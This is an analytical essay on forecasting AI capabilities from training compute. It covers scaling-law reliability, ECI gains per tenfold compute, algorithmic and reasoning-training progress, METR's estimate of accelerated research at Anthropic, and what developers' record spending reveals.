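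To predict skill, OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used at most a thousandth of its compute. Most of the predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. GPT-4 also did well on a reasoning task where larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones, so extending that trend would have wrongly predicted a decline.

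These results are less useful to outsiders than they look, because OpenAI could train a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4 and measure each one, which outsiders cannot do. OpenAI also left out problems that its smaller models almost never solved, because it could not estimate such low success rates reliably. Problems that require a new skill often start out in this group.

Part of the difficulty comes from how tests score answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's result tracked its training compute, first using the probability the model gave to the right answer and then after each step in converting that probability into a score.

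On a set of school science questions, the probability that models assigned to the right answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to about 40% when the measure was that probability relative to the other answer choices, and it fell further when each answer was scored only as right or wrong.

Whether a model gets a question right depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, so it gets the question right. A larger model might give those answers 4% and 5%. It is better at predicting the right answer, as expected from the scaling law, but it gets the question wrong.

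In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how common such irregularities are. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, it moved erratically, jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and then fell, or showed no trend.

Small changes in the setup also mattered. On one question-answering task, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices.

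The result is a good reason to distrust a forecast for a single benchmark, but it is weaker evidence about overall capability. Many of the models were tiny by current standards, and some tasks seemed to show no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

### Recovering a regular pattern from many models

Averaging over many tests removes much of the noise. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and looked for a few underlying abilities that could account for them. One general ability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three together accounted for about 97%.

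Within each family, the general ability rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explained more than 90% of its variation. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute. Using models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues could also predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks. But those predictions relied on GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, so they couldn't have been made from its budget alone.

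*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the benchmark scores attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. It defines the attainable score as the one that only the top 2% of finished models exceed. The estimates draw on about 5,000 existing sets of results and tests of more than 2,000 further models, covering 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. With 10²⁴ operations, the attainable score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on a test of broad knowledge and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

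These limits were fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the limit was within two percentage points of the expected share. Mathematics was the main exception, because better training kept raising the limit. Over the whole period, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters rose from about 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on the knowledge test.

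The study has two drawbacks for a forecaster. Its limits describe the best models of a given size, so an ordinary model will usually fall below them. Zhang and colleagues also compared successive periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped. They showed that the relation was fairly stable over time, but didn't test whether it holds for a model larger than any before it, the kind that reports of record spending usually concern.

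### How many ECI points ten times the compute should bring

The ECI combines many benchmarks, so it suits this kind of estimate better than any single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced the method behind the index and used it to measure the effect of compute. The paper compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family had four models with the same training recipe, so compute accounts for most of the differences within a family.

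On the paper's scale, capability rose by an average of 0.168 for each natural-logarithm unit of compute. A tenfold increase in compute is 2.3 such units, so it raises capability by 0.39. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on the paper's scale and 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores 2.65 and 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 9 ECI points. Calculated separately for each model family, the gain is 7 points for Llama 3.1, 10 for the original Llama and 11 for Llama 2.

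The conversion is approximate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives the index's reference score for GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting, but the paper lists GPT-5 at a high setting. Epoch AI also changed the index's statistical method in November 2026.

Ho and colleagues also found a close relation between their scale and METR's time horizons, so the gain can be expressed as an increase in time horizon too. The table applies their average estimates to other increases in compute.

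| Training compute compared with the last model | Reducible loss removed (2024 refit) | ECI points gained (range across families) | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12% | 3 (2–3) | 1.5 |
| 3 times | 18% | 4 (3–5) | 2 |
| 10 times | 34% | 9 (7–11) | 4 |
| 30 times | 45% | 14 (10–16) | 8 |
| 100 times | 56% | 18 (13–22) | 17 |

A difference of a few points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can visibly change benchmark results. In Epoch AI's data, a small version of GPT-5 with an ECI of 139 solved 8% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, while a somewhat larger version with an ECI of 142 solved 19%.

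The table also shows why a large increase in spending may imply only a modest gain. Tripling a budget in a year buys roughly 2.3 to 4 times the compute, depending on how chip prices change, so the expected gain is only about 3 to 5 points. If the compute estimate is off by a factor of two, the forecast changes by only about 3 points, so a rough estimate is often good enough.

Differences in efficiency can easily be larger. The 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found would correspond to about 15 ECI points at the Llama rate. They also found that developers' own technology could change the compute needed for a given capability by up to 61-fold, or about 16 points. These conversions are rough because their figures come from a different benchmark. A forecast for one developer's next flagship should be less uncertain, since the developer keeps many of its methods from one model to the next.

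### How much of the relation is due to compute

Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so a chart of ECI scores against training compute makes the effect of compute look larger than it is. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. They estimated that the models would have improved by about 0.30 units a year with no increase in compute. At the Llama rate, the remaining 0.25 units correspond to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year.

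The comparison within model families gives a gain of 9 points for a tenfold increase in compute. Attributing the whole yearly gain to compute would give about 20 points, so a little under half of that apparent effect is causal.

This split is very uncertain. The estimated gain at fixed compute ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so compute could account for anything from a tenth to four-fifths of the improvement. Adding more models does not necessarily reduce the uncertainty. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed 58 models with known compute and found that release date and compute together accounted for no more of the shared variation in scores than date alone, probably because later models also tend to be larger.

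The effects of better methods and more compute may not be separable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress in methods depends on the scale of the training run. If so, some of the gain that Ho's group credited to methods would not have happened without larger budgets, and the estimate of 9 points is too low.

The Llama estimate could be wrong for other reasons too. It comes from only 12 models, none trained to reason at length. Meta trained the models within each family on similar amounts of text, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of size, and increasing both size and data should bring somewhat more improvement. Epoch AI notes that compute figures are scarce for recent closed models, which makes it hard to check whether the same rate holds at the frontier.

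### Whether the returns are diminishing

People who disagree about diminishing returns are sometimes using different measures. Returns measured by loss must diminish. Under the 2024 refit, the first tenfold increase in compute beyond Chinchilla lowers the loss by 0.05, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.023. On the ECI, each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of points. On METR's measure, each tenfold increase multiplies the time horizon by about four, so the gain in hours keeps growing.

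The choice of measure also affects predictions about competition. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with small budgets will eventually catch up with the frontier, as long as some improvements in methods keep spreading through the industry. This is plausible if progress is measured by loss, because the advantage of having ten times a rival's compute shrinks as both developers approach the lowest achievable loss. ECI scores show no sign so far of a similar limit on capability.

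Whatever measure they use, people also disagree about whether the past pattern still holds. Some think each tenfold increase in compute still brings a steady gain, while others think that developers are running out of good text to train on, or that higher benchmark scores no longer lead to better work.

The record of the best models seems at first to support the steady view. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. Progress had already almost doubled its pace in spring 2024, according to another Epoch AI analysis. GPT-5's 25-fold gain in time horizon over GPT-4 was only somewhat smaller than GPT-4's 36-fold gain over GPT-3.

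But much of this progress came from reasoning models, whose developers had changed their methods as well as their budgets. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. At the Llama rate, 4.5-fold annual growth in compute would account for all 6 points, leaving none to attribute to better methods. Either these models got less of the new compute, which is likely, since developers were moving their effort to reasoning, or each increase in compute improved performance less than before.

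Mertens and colleagues found more direct evidence of steady returns. In their sample, which includes many small models, multiplying compute by a given factor raised scores by about as much in early 2025 as in late 2022.

GPT-4.5, released in early 2025 without reasoning training, provides a test at larger scale. If OpenAI gave it about ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be half a generation on the company's usual pattern, the extra compute should add 9 points at the Llama rate. GPT-4.5 actually scores about 12 points higher than GPT-4 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. That is consistent with a steady return to compute, but two years of better methods should have added about 14 points more. Much of the progress in those years came from reasoning training, which may explain most of the shortfall. Slightly lower returns to pre-training would also fit the result.

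If developers ran short of new text, each increase in compute would improve the model less than the last. The refit implies that a developer starting from Chinchilla with no new text could still remove 29% of the reducible loss by using ten times the training compute on a larger model. The next tenfold increase would remove only 18%, and the one after that 10%, compared with 34% each time if data grew too. The first gain would look almost normal, so one good result from a larger model cannot rule out a shortage. In practice, developers can soften the limit by reusing text or generating artificial text, which the formula leaves out.

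The 2026 results from Zhang and colleagues count against the claim that size has stopped helping. On the knowledge test, larger models still had a clear advantage at the end of the period studied, and better post-training had not removed it. The estimated benefit of size rose over time on both that test and the mathematics problems. But most of the models were openly available ones trained with much less compute than the leading commercial models, so a shortage that affects only the largest runs would not show up in these results.

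A November 2026 test gives some support to the objection about real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Kelly Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores.

This shows that a top benchmark score doesn't guarantee work of professional quality. Models may still be improving at such work, because a model can get much better and still fall short of a fixed standard. To measure that improvement, researchers would have to give the same tasks to successive models and compare the gains with those on the ECI. Until they do, the estimate of 9 points is best used to forecast benchmark performance, and forecasts of how well a model will do a job need a wider margin of error.

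## Allowing for changes in training methods and in compute used at run time

The estimate of nine ECI points for a tenfold increase in training compute assumes that methods stay the same. But between one model and the next, developers find better training methods and better data, and they let the finished model reason for longer before it answers. A developer that spends the same amount on final training runs in two successive years will therefore usually get a better model the second time, and may do so even if it spends less.

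### Counting better methods as extra compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers put better methods and more compute on one scale. Suppose a new method reaches a given capability with a third of the operations that the old one needed. Its efficiency factor, relative to the old method, is 3, and

effective compute = efficiency factor × training compute

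A run of 10²⁶ operations with a new training method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ operations if the old method would have needed that many to produce an equally capable model. "Method" here includes the training data, the design of the network and the training program.

Algorithmic progress is the growth of this factor over time, and estimates of its speed vary widely. Ho and other co-authors estimated in 2024 that pre-training efficiency tripled each year, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues put the gain at sixfold a year, with intervals from 2 to 50, and two other ways of analysing the data gave 10 and 20. In 2025, Aaron Scher guessed 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The Epoch AI article gives a guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

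The ranges are wide partly because outsiders know the training compute of so few models. Some of the statistical methods also falsely assume that all developers have equally good training methods at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could seriously bias the results, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of one estimate.

Comparing models from different developers can give absurd estimates of how fast training methods improve. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that gap reflected one month's progress in methods, efficiency would be growing more than 200 million-fold a year (5¹²). OpenAI's methods were probably already better than xAI's.

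Comparisons over longer periods are more believable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year from this and similar comparisons.

The ECI trend offers another rough check. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it accounts for about 6 of the 14 points that the best models gain annually. The other 8 points would take an eightfold yearly gain in efficiency, some of which would be longer reasoning at run time. But the best models' training compute has sometimes grown much more slowly than 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, so better methods must have accounted for more of the improvement in that period.

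### Whether a smaller run gets the full benefit

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tests this assumption. They trained small transformers, the network design behind today's language models, alongside LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the saving from using transformers grew as the models improved.

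Most of the other changes that Gundlach's group tested each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the reduction didn't depend on scale. The savings also overlapped. All the tested changes together made a small model about 8 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects gives nearly 22. A forecaster who multiplies the savings a developer claims for each new technique will therefore probably overestimate the total.

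When the group extended these results to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023, it could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over LSTMs. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352. Developers later trained on more text for a given model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, which contributed another factor of 3.7. Together these changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both improve efficiency more in larger runs.

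This is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions concern training runs of up to 10²³. The experiments also left out post-training and improvements in data, which may matter more now. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text that teaches the skills they want models to have, and one data supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. Models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than methods that only help at large scale.

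If Gundlach's group is right about current methods as well as past ones, a developer that cuts its training compute also loses part of the benefit of its methods. A forecaster should then use a lower efficiency factor for a smaller run than for a run that continues the usual growth in compute.

### How a model with a third of the compute can win

Suppose a developer trains one model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and its successor, a year later, with only 10²⁶. If training efficiency grew sixfold in that year, the successor's effective compute is 6 × 10²⁶ operations, the amount the older methods would need to match it. That is twice the older model's compute, so the successor should score about 3 ECI points higher. The table shows how the result depends on the rate of algorithmic progress.

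| Efficiency gain per year | Months until a third of the compute is enough | Effective compute after a year, relative to the old model | Change in ECI after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 19 | 0.7 | −2 |
| 3 times | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 times | 7 | 2 | +3 |
| 10 times | 6 | 3.3 | +5 |
| 50 times | 3 | 17 | +11 |

Across most of the plausible range of progress, the smaller run matches or beats its predecessor within a year. With sixfold progress, the gain is 3 points, compared with about 7 if compute had not been cut. The best models gain about 14 points a year, so the successor would be better than the old model but well below the trend.

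### What reasoning training added

Reasoning training is the most important recent change in method. It rewards successful attempts, so the model learns helpful habits, such as checking its steps or trying another approach when one fails. The model also learns to make good use of long reasoning, so part of the improvement appears only if the developer or user pays for more compute at run time.

The early gains were large. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 77%. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o, using less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute for the extra training. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed GPT-4o's score very little.

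Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. The saving varies between benchmarks, and the data behind the estimate are limited. At the Llama rate, a tenfold saving is equivalent to about 9 ECI points, enough to explain how OpenAI could make GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4.5 and still improve on it.

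A developer can make this switch only once. After that, improvement has to come from doing more reasoning training or doing it better. At first, doing more was cheap. Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year.

Reasoning training could not keep growing tenfold every four months. If a model uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reasoning training, a tenfold increase in reasoning training raises the total from 101 units to 110, or by 9%. A second tenfold increase brings the total to 200, and a third brings it to 1,100. The developer would reach that total within a year. Reasoning training would then account for most of the compute, so it could grow only about as fast as the whole training budget.

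### Whether reinforcement learning keeps paying

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that further gains from reinforcement learning, the technique behind reasoning training, would be very expensive. Ord estimated that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as using three times the compute at run time, while ten times as much pre-training improves it about as much as using thirty times the compute at run time. Matching a tenfold increase in pre-training would therefore take roughly a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning.

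In the example above, a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies total training compute by about 11 if it starts from 1 unit, and by 500 if it starts from 100 units. On this view, developers could scale up reinforcement learning this much with a far smaller increase in total compute only while it was a tiny part of the total, so they cannot do it again.

Epoch AI, by contrast, judged that when reasoning models were new, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Both views can be right if returns were high at first and then fell. But they lead to different forecasts for a developer that already spends heavily on reinforcement learning, because Ord's rates imply that most of the next increase in that spending would bring little improvement.

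There are two good replies to Ord. First, the exchange rate can change as developers improve training methods. Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which better algorithms changed how steeply results rose with compute. Second, Ord measures the benefit of training by the run-time compute that would replace it, which only works while extra run-time compute still helps. Once a weaker model's results have levelled off, no amount of extra reasoning will match a better-trained model, so the exchange rate undervalues the training.

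Releases in 2026 give no sign that progress has stalled for this reason. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability and attributed the speedup to reasoning models. But developers' budgets were also rising, so these results don't show that the gains were cheap.

Claude Mythos, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations that spring, was a large advance, but it also cost users about five times as much as earlier models. That price suggests that it was about five times larger. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists an unusually large increase in training compute among the possible explanations, along with better general skills at long tasks. Outsiders can't tell how much of the advance came from reinforcement learning. Ord's argument is therefore a reason to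 expect less from further reinforcement learning than from the early increases, but given the 2026 results, it doesn't justify forecasting a slowdown.

### Letting the finished model compute for longer

A developer can also improve results after training by letting the model use more inference compute on each problem. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimated how much extra inference compute makes up for less training compute. For each level of training compute, it averaged the ten best scores that models reached with a given number of tokens.

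Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 111,300 for the others. Ruiloba Portilla puts the increase in inference compute at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, for each tenfold reduction in training compute. The token counts show a 14-fold increase, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude.

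A smaller model needs fewer operations per token, so token counts are not an exact measure of compute. If a developer divides its compute evenly between model size and data, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only about 4.5 times the operations.

Compute used at run time can replace training compute only up to a point. In every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the tests their scores levelled off later. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens, so the best results required both more training compute and more tokens.

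The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the task. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b alongside gpt-oss-120b, which it trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model scored higher at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. On an easier test of customer service with software tools, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the larger one could already do most of what the task required. On the hardest problems, extra reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for more training, and these are the problems where people most want to know what the next model will do.

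The main risk for a forecaster is comparing two models that used very different amounts of inference compute. If the new model's published score comes from its highest reasoning setting and the old one's from a medium setting, some of the improvement doesn't come from training. Inference has also become much cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year, though another way of averaging the same data gives 27-fold. Developers can therefore offer much longer reasoning without charging more, and users can get better results even if training budgets stay flat.

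### When one model's training benefits another

The definition of training compute is hard to apply when a developer uses one model to train another. In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed predictions of a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Developers also train models on *synthetic data*, which is text written by other models. According to Epoch AI, generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model. The text came from GPT-4o, a stronger model.

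Suppose training a teacher takes 100 units of compute, producing its predictions takes 5, and training the student takes 10. The student's training compute could reasonably be counted as 10, 15 or 115 units. If the teacher helps train four students, a quarter of the teacher's compute might be counted toward each. The definition that includes only the final run gives 10 and treats the teacher's contribution as an improvement in method. A forecaster can use any of these conventions but has to use the same one for both models being compared, or the ratio of their training compute will be meaningless.

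Distillation also means that spending on a disappointing model may not be wasted. *The least understood driver of AI progress* says there is some chance that OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 partly on the outputs of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that developers with little compute can also catch up by training on text from their rivals' models, though this alone won't put them ahead.

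Distillation explains how a small model can approach the best existing one, but it less easily explains how the best models improve, because the student normally depends on a teacher that is already capable. Ord has suggested that a developer could get around this limit by having a model reason at great length to produce better answers than it normally gives, then training a successor of similar size to give those answers directly. Repeating the process would turn inference compute into better models. Cheaper inference makes this more practical, but Ruiloba Portilla found only circumstantial evidence that developers are doing it.

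### How research compute pays for better methods

Everything so far suggests giving less weight to spending, because a model can improve without a larger final run. But better methods cost money too, partly because small experiments can mislead researchers. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Testing at larger scale takes a lot of compute. OpenAI's research compute probably grew in 2025 even as its final run shrank, so a forecaster who looked only at the final run would have missed that growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this effect in its forecasts by letting investment in compute speed up algorithmic progress.

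The best recent evidence on the pace of research comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

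Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when the data include other developers' models, and that other choices of analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including unreleased models also matters, because someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace was unchanged apart from a single jump at Mythos, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

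METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

If overall progress doubles in speed while training compute grows no faster than before, methods must be improving at more than twice their old rate. Suppose compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If the total rises from two units to four and compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that methods would need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

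Tadepalli accepts METR's estimate of the speed-up but thinks it gives AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, which leaves open an increase in research compute. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

rate of progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI made researchers four times as productive and research compute stayed the same, methods would improve 2.1 times as fast. But the researchers would have far more ideas than they could test, so the company would have good reason to give them four times the compute as well. Methods would then improve four times as fast, with labour contributing 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) and compute 45%. If METR's 80% is divided in the same proportions, AI accounts for 44% of the total speed-up and research compute for 36%.

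Tadepalli inferred the figure from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring what research compute contributed. Tadepalli also assumed that Anthropic could add compute without paying more per unit. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026 suggest that it may have expanded research compute by less than Tadepalli's model implies, in which case AI's contribution would be larger. Even so, the basic objection is sound, because METR's finding about training compute is little evidence of whether total spending on compute mattered.

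Greenblatt's model also gives a rough estimate that doubling research compute, with the same researchers, would make methods improve about 37% faster. If better methods normally add 7 ECI points a year, they would then add nearly 10. The extra 3 points are about what a developer would gain by doubling the compute of its final training run.

A larger final run improves the model it produces, but extra experiments improve that model only if they produce a useful method before the run starts. Some will help only later models. Developers also need more and more research to keep improving at the same pace, because they find the easiest improvements first, as Cotra points out. Part of any increase in research compute therefore only maintains the existing trend.

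## Judging what a developer's willingness to spend reveals

Paying for a large training run gives the model more compute. The decision to pay may also reveal what the developer has learned from its small-scale tests, but only if managers would hold back when the tests look bad.

### When spending is a credible signal

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an act that takes money or effort can reveal something that other people can't observe. Employers can't directly see an applicant's ability, but abler people find education easier. If the extra pay for a degree justifies the effort for abler people but not for others, the degree identifies the abler ones, even if they learned nothing useful. This works only because the degree is harder for less able people to get, so a degree that was expensive but equally hard for everyone would reveal nothing about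 ability.

A training run costs the same whether early tests went well or badly, but the developer can expect a higher return if they went well. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and a strong model would bring in $2 billion. If the chance of producing a strong model is 80% after good tests and 30% after poor ones, the expected return is $1.6 billion after good tests and $0.6 billion after poor ones. The developer goes ahead only after good tests, so others can infer from its decision how the tests went.

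If a strong model would bring in $10 billion, the expected return is $8 billion after good tests and $3 billion after poor ones. Both exceed the cost of the run, so the developer goes ahead either way and outsiders learn nothing about the test results. With these probabilities, the decision reveals the results only if a strong model is worth between about $1.25 billion and $3.3 billion. The more a developer stands to gain from a strong model, the less outsiders can infer about its private results from its willingness to pay for one run.

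Anthropic appears to be in the second position. Its revenue was nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its money on hand at $131 billion. The higher of the two rough estimates given earlier for its final runs is $1.8 billion a quarter, less than 2% of that money. Anthropic could easily afford such a run after mediocre test results, and would have good reason to try it.

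Managers also can't base spending decisions on tests that nobody has done yet. When Anthropic reserves computing that starts between 2028 and 2031, its researchers can't have tested the models that will use it. Test results are more likely to affect a later decision about how much of the available computing to give a particular training run, but developers seldom announce that decision.

Enlarging a training run can be especially costly when a developer is short of computing capacity. Axios reports that Anthropic has lacked the capacity to keep up with demand, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages. If a developer in that position diverted chips from customers to a training run, it would give up revenue for the sake of the model. But outsiders who see only the usage limits can't tell whether training or a surge in customers caused them.

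### Other reasons for the same spending

Executives describe buying compute mainly as a bet on demand. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said on a podcast that "if you buy too much compute, you go out of business" (Phillips, 2026, *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company*). Rao thinks buying too little is just as dangerous, because the company then can't serve its customers or stay at the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much.

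These statements imply that a company that risks bankruptcy should be confident about its total revenue a year or two ahead before it buys. That revenue depends on much more than the next model, so the statements support the signalling argument less than they may seem to. Rao says the range of outcomes over that period is very wide because small differences in growth compound. A business that grows by 10% a month is about 10 times as large after two years, while one growing by 15% a month is about 29 times as large. Managers who expect the faster growth will order far more chips than those who expect the slower growth, even if both have the same hopes for the next model.

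Competition can make a developer spend more after poor results. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that improves their successors. A company that believes this can't respond to a disappointing test by cutting its spending. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's models were weaker than its rivals' in the third quarter of 2026, when its compute bill rose sharply. Some of that money may have gone towards better models that came later, but the high spending was not a sign that things were going well at the time.

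Developers also have reasons to reserve chips early regardless of their test results. Compute bought at short notice costs more, and a rival may take the best of the supply. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis warned that OpenAI's purchases could push Anthropic towards lower-quality compute, according to Axios. Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also build AI products, and Anthropic warned in its filing that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports.

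Raising money gives developers another reason to publicise large spending plans. When Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, Fortune (2026) interpreted the announcement as a signal that the company meant to reach the stock market before OpenAI. Ambitious spending plans can make a company look confident to investors, whether or not its researchers are. They can also deter investors; Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares. A developer that keeps spending when investors disapprove is giving something up, so its spending is a somewhat more credible signal of confidence.

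The timing of an announcement may be unrelated to research. The many headlines about Anthropic's commitments in autumn 2026 followed the timetable of its share sale, not a new research result.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that files to sell shares must list its *risk factors*, the things that could harm its business. Anthropic warns in its filing that its ability to develop and improve frontier models depends on access to "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". This is a weaker claim than saying that more compute will produce better models. Almost any developer could truthfully write the same sentence, whether its next model looked excellent or poor, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

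In its filing, Anthropic says it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments, and expects its growth to slow, according to Kahn. Many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic therefore made the commitments before securing the revenue to pay for them, so they show what it hopes to sell over many years rather than what it has already seen in a particular model.

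On 2 November, Anthropic added a passage that is more informative about future models than any of the spending figures. It wrote that, based on its internal estimates and expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and meeting it could bring extra safety rules, Rijo reports.

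A developer that expected little from its next models would have been less likely to write this passage in its share filing, because false statements there can lead to lawsuits and the extra rules would be a burden. But the passage might also attract investors, and companies have a legal incentive to warn of anything that might happen. It also concerns the pace of research and does not forecast benchmark scores. A forecaster who has already accounted for METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up should raise their forecast only slightly because of the passage.

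### How far record spending should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks a developer's next model has a 30% chance of beating the trend forecast, and then reads that the developer's spending has reached a record. Nobody has counted how often such reports precede good and bad models, so suppose, for illustration, that record spending is reported in 95% of cases where the next model beats the trend and in 85% of cases where it doesn't.

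likelihood ratio = 95% ÷ 85% ≈ 1.12

The prior odds are 30:70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.12 gives 0.48, which is a probability of about 32%, two percentage points higher than before the report.

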